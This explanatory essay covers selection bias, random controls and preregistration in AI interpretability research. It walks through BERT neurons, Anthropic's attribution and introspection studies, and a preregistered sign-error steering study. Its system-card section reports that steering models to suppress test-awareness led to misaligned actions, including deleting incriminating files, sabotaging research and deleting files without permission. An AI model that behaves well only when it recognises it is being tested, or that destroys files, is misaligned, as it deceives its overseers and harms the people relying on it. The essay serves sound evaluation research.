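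Zhu drew five classes at random from the layoffs group and five from the hiring group to see how the stories developed. Zhu stated that this sample was not an estimate of how often each event occurs. It included equal numbers from each group, although layoffs were almost twice as common as hiring.

Even a large, well-weighted random sample can't show that one chosen feature works. If 90% of the sampled features steer the model as labeled, the feature a paper highlights may still be among the 10% that don't, especially if the researcher chose it because it was unusual. But a sample does help estimate the prior odds, the most uncertain number in the earlier calculation of how many positive results are true. If 12 of 50 features picked by label work, the probability that another feature picked the same way works is between about 13% and 38%. If that feature then reaches six out of 20 in a single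 steering test, the probability rises to between 89% and 97%.

### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

Labels come from the most activating texts, so the choice of texts matters before any intervention begins. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this early on in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs on Quora, descriptions of past events that began with dates on Wikipedia, and descriptions of people handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, in novels. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and probably given the neuron the wrong label.

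To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and added random directions for comparison. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and judged whether the sentences in each set had anything in common. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern | 95% interval |
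|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 20 of 25 | 59% to 93% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 27 of 33 | 65% to 93% |
| Drawn at random | 4 of 29 | 4% to 32% |

The top-activating sentences clearly had more in common than random sentences did. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top-activating sentences is not evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent a concept.

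Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. This average is fairly uncertain because the 25 sets in the table are spread over all four datasets, so they probably came from fewer than 25 different neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences within a dataset that are furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, and those from another dataset will form a different group. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

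*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice in studying neurons that promote one particular next token. The researchers expected these neurons to behave more consistently than most. They also checked that the most activating prompts in each of their sets came from at least two parts of the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active only in one kind of text. Requiring two sources is a fairly weak safeguard, since both could contain similar writing.

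### Selection in Anthropic's research papers

Anthropic has published some of the clearest statements about selection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others, and tested it with interventions. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they suppressed its "Texas" features and activated "California" ones.

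"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" tried. It describes its examples as success cases and existence proofs, and as a "biased sample". Features for planned rhyme words appeared in only about half of the poems investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes or the tools sometimes miss the relevant features. Readers who see only the published example, in which the model plans to end a line with "rabbit", could easily conclude that it always plans.

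Few papers report such a rate, but "about a quarter" is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. A quarter of 20 prompts would be compatible with a true rate from 9% to 49%, and a quarter of 200 with a rate from 19% to 32%. Both ranges assume that the prompts were drawn at random, and Lindsey and colleagues say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. The rate also measures how often they felt they had learned something, not how often a graph is correct.

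They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to choose their case studies before running these tests. The examples therefore probably don't favor prompts on which the interventions succeeded, though they do favor prompts on which the graphs were easy to read.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, steered it with a vector for some concept, and asked whether it detected anything. They label their first set of detailed examples "intentionally cherry-picked" and explain that they selected the steering strengths and the prompts used to build the vectors. They did not select among responses, which they generated at temperature 0.

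They then repeated the experiment with 50 randomly selected words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly identified the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

If the 20% is ten of 50 trials, its 95% interval is 10% to 34%. Choosing the best layer and strength probably inflated the rate a little, but a reworded prompt gave 18% in 50 trials, so luck in that choice is unlikely to explain the whole result. The rate also depends on which words were tested, because the model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When the researchers asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 trials suggested introspection.

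The study also includes a control with random vectors. The model detected none of these until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and only nine in 100 at that length, whereas concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. The criterion for success was also looser for random vectors, since the model only had to detect them, while with a concept vector it also had to identify the concept.

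*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study of open models, also reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across diverse prompts. Anthropic's result therefore extends to other models and other wordings of the question.

### Random controls in system cards

Anthropic also runs steering experiments before releasing models, to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers inhibited 14 vectors that they thought might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. On 100 prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, it took no misaligned actions without steering. Inhibiting the most effective vectors raised the rate to 8% or 9%, while inhibiting most of the others gave rates between 0% and 5%.

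The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones, and the model took no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that steering with a vector of that length doesn't usually cause misaligned actions, but ten features is a small sample. Even if 26% of all features could cause misaligned actions on these prompts, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time. If a single chosen vector has a larger effect than all ten random ones, the p-value is no lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. The evidence is stronger here because several of the chosen vectors had an effect.

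The random features had the same length as the chosen SAE features, but the four vectors from contrasting prompts varied in length, so the random features weren't an exact control for them. Anthropic also tuned the steering strengths by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without degrading the text.

Anthropic describes the effect as "highly dataset-dependent". Inhibiting the vectors produced misaligned actions on at most a few of the 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, and on none of the prompts about financial crime. The card also prints a transcript in which the steered model deletes incriminating files. That transcript comes from a set of 100 prompts, and even the most effective vector produced misaligned actions on at most nine of them.

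The Mythos Preview card includes a similar experiment with a different kind of control. Anthropic inhibited three vectors related to testing and monitoring, and compared them with "several random vectors" made from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. This control helps show whether the subject of the contrast matters, but not how often a random SAE feature would have the same effect.

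In a separate experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic tested "a large panel of candidate features" and found three groups with reliable effects. The card doesn't give the number of candidates, so readers can't calculate what share worked.

Selection can also affect which measurements appear for a given case. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the Mythos Preview card doesn't report results from its two main toolkits together on the episodes most relevant to alignment. Peiris identifies two hypotheses consistent with the published results. Choosing episodes at random wouldn't fix this unless the researchers also applied the same tools to each one.

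### Two papers that limit their own claims

Selecting cases for a strong effect is legitimate when the conclusion doesn't depend on how common those cases are. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, asked whether steering with a function vector recreates the activation a model would naturally produce for the task. For each of two models, they used separate calibration data to choose a task, layer and strength at which steering worked well, then tested these settings on 64 new prompts. They state that this selection lets them study how steering works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds across tasks or layers.

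In these settings, the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in activations. Copying in the natural activation at the same layer produced less than 2% of the gain from copying in the natural activations at every remaining layer. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation. One clear example is enough to establish this, so choosing favorable settings doesn't weaken the conclusion. Choosing them would be a serious problem if Shih and colleagues claimed that steering *usually* works this way.

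Zhu is similarly careful about a set of 50 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, which served "only as an exploratory check" that the effect of rounding wasn't confined to one prompt. The model's text changed within eight tokens on 12 of the 50 prompts, within 16 tokens on 24, and within 32 tokens on 36. The usual confidence interval for the eight-token rate is 13% to 38%. But Zhu deliberately used an order of addition that disturbed the activations as much as possible, so that interval would be for something close to a worst case. Ordinary differences between computers might change the text much less often.

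## What does preregistration add, and what does it miss?

Even if a researcher samples features at random and holds out prompts, she can still decide how to score the held-out answers after reading them, or decide not to publish. Preregistration is meant to prevent both. Before seeing any test data, she writes down her hypotheses, analysis and the result that would count as a success, and stores the document somewhere that records the date. She can still try other analyses afterwards, but she must report them as exploratory.

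Clinical researchers adopted preregistration before psychologists did. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). Vaccaro wants to extend preregistration to experiments that use language models in place of human participants. These experiments, like steering experiments, can be set up in many defensible ways and cost almost nothing to rerun.

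### What a plan has to fix

Suppose the researcher has found a "doubt" feature in a scan and wants to confirm it on 100 held-out prompts. Without steering, the model expresses doubt in about 10% of its responses to these prompts. Her preregistered plan needs to specify every choice that could change her conclusion.

| What to fix | Example entry | What she could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | A stored file of 100 prompts, from templates she didn't use in the search | Swap in prompts that suit the feature |
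| Layer and token positions | Layer 15, generated tokens only | Move to a layer that works better |
| Recipe for the direction | One numbered feature of a named SAE, scaled to length 1 | Mix in a second feature |
| Coefficient | 8, with no sweep | Report the best of several |
| Controls | 19 random directions of the same length, from a stated random seed | Keep only the weakest controls |
| Scoring | The judge's model version, instructions and cutoff | Reword the instructions |
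| Exclusions | None; broken answers count as not doubtful | Drop failures as "incoherent" |
| Denominator | All 100 prompts | Count only the prompts that responded |
| Pass mark | At least 25 doubtful answers, and more than any control | Call 14 a promising trend |

If the feature were no better than a random direction, it would beat all 19 controls one time in 20. Sixteen doubtful answers would be enough for statistical significance, but she sets the threshold at 25 because a small increase wouldn't interest her. A feature that truly produces doubtful answers 30% of the time would still reach 25 about 89% of the time.

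A preregistered plan can include branches as long as researchers write them in advance. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as switching to harder test items if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. Under the template, researchers should also disclose the pilot work, including how many prompt versions they tried.

### What a held-out set leaves open

Even with held-out data, a researcher can choose her comparison after seeing the result. *Before the Choice* (2026) shows how much that can matter, although it tests a probe, not an intervention. Its preregistered plan required the probe to beat four baselines, with the whole confidence interval for each difference above zero. The probe beat one baseline by 2 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 3.8), roughly tied with two others, and did 17 points worse than the last. The researchers reported that the hypothesis had failed and didn't run the follow-up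 tests that depended on it. Without the plan, they could have reported only the favourable comparison, which was statistically significant on its own.

Preregistration also makes it harder to omit a failed prediction. *Not One Belief* (2026) registered two hypotheses about how a language model's confidence responds to misleading persuasion. The first was that the model's stated confidence would rise, but it fell. The second was that a probe would predict correct answers better than stated confidence does, but the probe's advantage was small and could have been due to chance. The paper reports both failures and labels nearly everything else exploratory. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) also reports a result opposite to its registered prediction about the geometry of SAE features.

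This protection depends on where the plan is stored. A public registry shows that a study existed even if nobody publishes it, whereas a researcher with a private repository could freeze ten plans and publish one. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. It prints a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets readers check that a copy of the plan is unaltered, but a hash first published with the results can't prove that the plan came before them.

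### The sign-error study

Interpretability researchers often find where in a network a behaviour seems to arise and then intervene there, assuming that this will change the behaviour. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested this assumption with preregistered predictions about errors in mathematics.

In each error, a model solves a long problem correctly except for one wrong plus or minus sign. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B was calculating the determinant of a 4×4 matrix and put a minus instead of a plus before the third term, so it answered 323 instead of 83. The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied.

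The researchers collected such errors, along with correct solutions, from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They used a discovery batch of 1,000 cases to choose layers and set pass marks, and kept a separate batch of 2,253 for the tests. In each test, they replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign and measured the sign's lead, meaning the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign.

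Their direction comes from the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. They subtracted the row for "+" from the row for "−", rescaled the result to match the model's final normalisation step, and set its length to 1. Call this direction *d*. In two late layers, they then changed the output *m* of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately):

*m* becomes *m* − *α*(*m*·*d*)*d*

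Setting *α* = 1 removes the part of the output that lies along *d*, and *α* = 3 reverses that part and doubles its size. The sign flips if its lead falls below zero. This method uses only the model's weights, so the researchers could not have fitted the direction to cases where it happened to work, though they did choose the layers from data.

The table gives the held-out results at *α* = 3 for errors in which the model had written a minus.

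| Model | Determinants: flipped | Average change in lead | Integration: flipped | Average change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 of 41 | −5.4 | 15 of 28 | −4.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 39 of 114 | −1.0 | 39 of 56 | −6.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 121 | −4.5 | 13 of 14 | −20.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6 of 25 | −8.1 | 10 of 25 | −7.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 5 of 122 | −9.0 | 3 of 68 | −15.1 |

Over both batches, the sign direction flipped 294 of 923 such errors, while random directions of matched size flipped one. Chance or general disturbance can't explain a difference that large. In Llama, the same intervention also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs in determinants into wrong plus signs. It seems to remove minus signs whether or not they are right, so the direction doesn't represent mistakes.

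Phi-4's results on determinants show why the metric needs to be fixed in advance. The intervention changed the wrong sign's lead over the correct one more in Phi-4 than in any other model, so a researcher who measured the average change would call Phi-4 the most steerable of the five, even though its answers flipped least often. Few flipped because the wrong sign started with a median lead of 17.8 logits, far above the other models, and the intervention only cut that lead by roughly half.

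For each model, the researchers committed a plan, the held-out cases and the list of layers to git, a system that records every version of a file. Each plan made six predictions:

1. The network settles on the sign in its late layers.
2. The chosen layers push towards the sign the model wrote.
3. One direction separates cases with a minus from cases with a plus.
4. Removing the direction or ablating the layers reduces the lead.
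5. Correct answers respond in a specified way.
6. Steering flips errors, while a random direction does nothing.

For Phi-4, the plan predicted that the last three kinds of test would have little effect. It set a limit of 10% on flips from steering, and in the held-out cases steering flipped six of 145, or 4%. A weak intervention can easily fulfil a prediction of failure, but this one clearly affected the model, since the average lead fell by eight logits. In the discovery cases, steering a single layer at four times the strength flipped 12 of 57 errors.

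Across the five models, 23 of the 29 scored predictions met their pass marks. A thirtieth prediction was not scored because the researchers withdrew its pass mark before taking any measurements.

### An audit of the scorecard

The total of 23 is slightly generous. It includes Llama's steering test, which the researchers added after freezing the plan and label exploratory. They also scored two similar results differently. On its first prediction, Phi-4 passed for determinants but narrowly missed for integration (92.2% against a threshold of 95%), and they counted this as a success under the plan's pooled rule. Mistral also passed for determinants and missed for integration, but they scored it as a near-miss. Without the exploratory test, and with Phi-4 scored like Mistral, the total would be 21 of 28, which barely changes the overall result.

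Some of the preregistered criteria were very easy to meet. Gemma's steering counted as a success if it flipped at least 5% of errors, while Phi-4's counted as the predicted failure if it flipped at most 10%. A 7% rate in both models would have confirmed both predictions. The actual rates were 27% and 4%, so the overlap did not affect the results. Qwen's criterion for steerability required no flips, only that the lead keep falling as the dose rose and that a random direction have no effect, and Phi-4 might well have met it.

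The researchers froze the plans for Llama's determinants and Qwen on August 31, 2026 and the plan for Phi-4 on September 15, and they used what they had learned from earlier models to set later marks. This is reasonable, and each plan still came before the held-out results for its own model. But the 29 predictions aren't independent tests of a theory written down at the start. For the third prediction, the researchers used the discovery data to predict opposite results in different models. This led to Qwen's only outright miss, where cases with a minus and cases with a plus came out in the wrong order at both frozen layers.

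Phi-4's resistance may also have been less surprising than it looks on the scorecard. In the discovery batch, steering had flipped one of 51 determinant errors and one of 40 integration errors. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers ran that test before freezing the plan. If they did, the held-out result successfully replicates the earlier one on new problems, but it isn't evidence that anyone can predict resistance without first trying to steer.

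The paper gives conflicting accounts of how Gemma's layers were chosen. According to the main text and the steering appendix, the researchers chose layers 58 and 60 from discovery data. According to the preregistration appendix, they froze layers 55 and 58, held-out data later favored 58 and 60, and the main text uses those better layers. If the second account is right, the test data influenced the choice of layers behind the main text's Gemma results. The scorecard gives 18 flips for Gemma, supposedly at the frozen layers, and the steering tables give 17 plus one for layers 58 and 60. The matching counts suggest both describe the same run, so one appendix has probably named the wrong layers. Readers should be able to settle this from the public repository, which contains the frozen files and their history.

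The choice of denominator matters as much as the pass mark. Gemma's 18 flips are 14% of its 126 held-out determinant errors, but the scorecard uses 27%, the rate among the 66 errors whose lead was positive before steering. Among errors with a wrong minus, the rate is 17 of 41, or 41%. Exclusions also change the rate. The plan left out errors whose lead peaked in the first few layers, which removed 48 of Qwen's 73 held-out determinant errors with a wrong minus. Six of the remaining 25 flipped, a rate of 24%. If the other 48 had stayed in and none had flipped, the rate would have been 8%. These choices are defensible, but a researcher who made them after seeing the results could have picked from very different headline figures.

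The main effect replicated in the held-out batch. With Phi-4 and the one combination without discovery data excluded, steering flipped 47% of the discovery errors with a wrong minus and 46% of the held-out ones. This shows little sign of the winner's curse, probably because the steering direction came from the weights. The highest rate in the study, 93%, is 13 of 14 cases, with a 95% interval from 66% to nearly 100%.

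The discovery batch badly understated the side effects of steering. Steering Gemma broke four of 33 correct minus signs (12%) in the discovery determinants but 70 of 93 (75%) in the held-out ones. The researchers had selected the discovery solutions to help find the layers, rather than drawing them at random. The main text combines the batches into a single rate of 59%, which hides the difference between them.

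### Other predictions in interpretability

Interpretability researchers were already recording predictions before they began writing formal plans. In early 2023, Alex Turner's team wrote down their expectations while studying a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes, to guard against hindsight. That March they also posted questions about their findings so that outsiders could estimate probabilities before the results came out. Recorded predictions show who was surprised and by what, but they do little to prevent flexible analysis because they don't fix the number of tests or the criterion for success in advance.

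Before running any experiments for *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made numerical predictions that could clearly fail, giving a range for how accurately function vectors would perform each of 12 tasks. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, nine tasks worked well enough for further tests. Accuracy was within the predicted range on two of them and above it on the other seven. Nadaf predicted 35% to 55% accuracy for past tenses, and the result was 89%. He included capitalising a word as a task that should fail, with at most 5% accuracy, but the result was 41%.

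The published ranges clearly show how poorly he had understood which tasks would work, something most papers never reveal. But each accuracy is an average at the best layer and the best of at least eight steering strengths. Choosing the best settings inflates the results somewhat, so a range set without allowing for this is easier to exceed.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Registered reports provide the clearest evidence that committing to a plan in advance changes published results. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, before anyone collects the data. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may undertake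 because they doubt the original result, but the rate was still only 50% among the others.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar drop in large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, so researchers free to choose the outcome afterwards could have reported many more successes. But standard treatment also improved over those decades, which left new drugs less room to help, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

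Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis, but positive results were about as common and effects were no smaller. Vaccaro reads the early evidence more favourably, as showing smaller effects and more null results.

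The difference between the formats probably explains much of this. A registered report guarantees publication, and reviewers can reject a vague plan before the study begins. Ordinary preregistrations, including those in the sign-error study, offer neither protection. Interpretability researchers shouldn't expect a dated file in a repository to have the effect that Scheel and colleagues found.

### Room for exploration

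Many good findings in interpretability started when someone noticed something odd, and critics worry that mandatory preregistration would discourage this. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory, and can then confirm the best ones in a second study.

Chen (2026) separated exploration from confirmation within one paper, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. He studied a common test of SAE feature labels, in which a language model reads a label and judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit it. Chen suspected that the marks alone revealed the answers. After looking at the data, he found a rule that ignores the label and compares the number of marked tokens in each passage. It scored 0.905, where 0.5 is chance. He then froze the rule and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for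 the language models. Chen uses a dagger to mark every analysis he chose after seeing the data.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) has a category between fully preregistered tests and open exploration, for analyses that the researchers thought of late but decided how to interpret before running. Deciding this in advance takes little effort and removes one forking path, the choice of interpretation after seeing the results, even when a full plan isn't practical.

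### Running the test before freezing the plan

Horton, Filippas and Manning, economists who use language models as simulated people, doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A researcher could run every version, keep the one that works, and register it as if it hadn't been run yet. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments are a reason to want preregistered plans, because they make hidden searches more likely. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can still lie, and relies on disclosure of the pilot work to make lying riskier.

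The objection is stronger in interpretability than in psychology. In the sign-error study, the held-out cases were in the same commit as the plan and the models were freely available, so the researchers could have run the test before committing the plan, and the plan's date can't rule that out.

Registered predictions that fail are some evidence of honesty, because researchers who had secretly run the tests first would be unlikely to register many wrong predictions. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, lists 18 predictions, which the researchers wrote after long experience with the same measurements. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. The four near-misses on Gemma are evidence of the same kind.

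A stronger safeguard is to use test prompts that don't yet exist when the researcher freezes the plan. She could register a program that generates the prompts and take its random seed from a later public event, such as a lottery draw. This would suit tasks such as computing determinants, where a program already generates the matrices.

### Vague plans and bad measures

Preregistering only the prediction that "steering will increase doubt" rules out very little. To check whether a plan is specific enough, it helps to ask whether a stranger could reach the same verdict from the plan and the data. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* goes further by freezing the analysis code, which stops running if anyone has altered a registered file.

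Nadaf's main hypothesis shows what can happen without this precision. The abstract says he expected that wherever steering fails, the logit lens would also fail to read the right answer from the model's intermediate layers. There would then be no tasks that the lens can read but steering can't change. The introduction says he expected to find such tasks. He found three among 72 model-task combinations, which is too many for the first version and very few for the second. He says plainly that he was wrong, but readers can't tell exactly which prediction failed.

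Even a precise plan tests only one of many reasonable designs. Vaccaro tested whether language models, like people, are swayed by an irrelevant number, using 2,430 combinations of settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so the result of a preregistered test could have depended heavily on which combination the plan specified. She suggests preregistering a multiverse analysis, including the rule for summarising its results.

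Preregistration can also commit researchers to a measure that turns out to be wrong. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* preregistered a rule, including its thresholds, for finding features that make a model switch to a different but coherent way of speaking. The researchers then steered with 50 features and generated 12,000 answers. The rule flagged one feature, but when they read its outputs, they found words separated by commas with no sentence structure. The check for repetitive text had missed this because no word appeared twice in a row.

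Another part of the rule treated text as incoherent if the unsteered model gave it a very low probability. But repetitive nonsense is easy to predict and a coherent change of voice is not, so the rule accepted the nonsense and rejected the paper's own best example of a switch. The researchers then amended the rule to require a more varied vocabulary. They report that one of 50 features passed the frozen rule and none passed the amended one, and they explain why they made the change.
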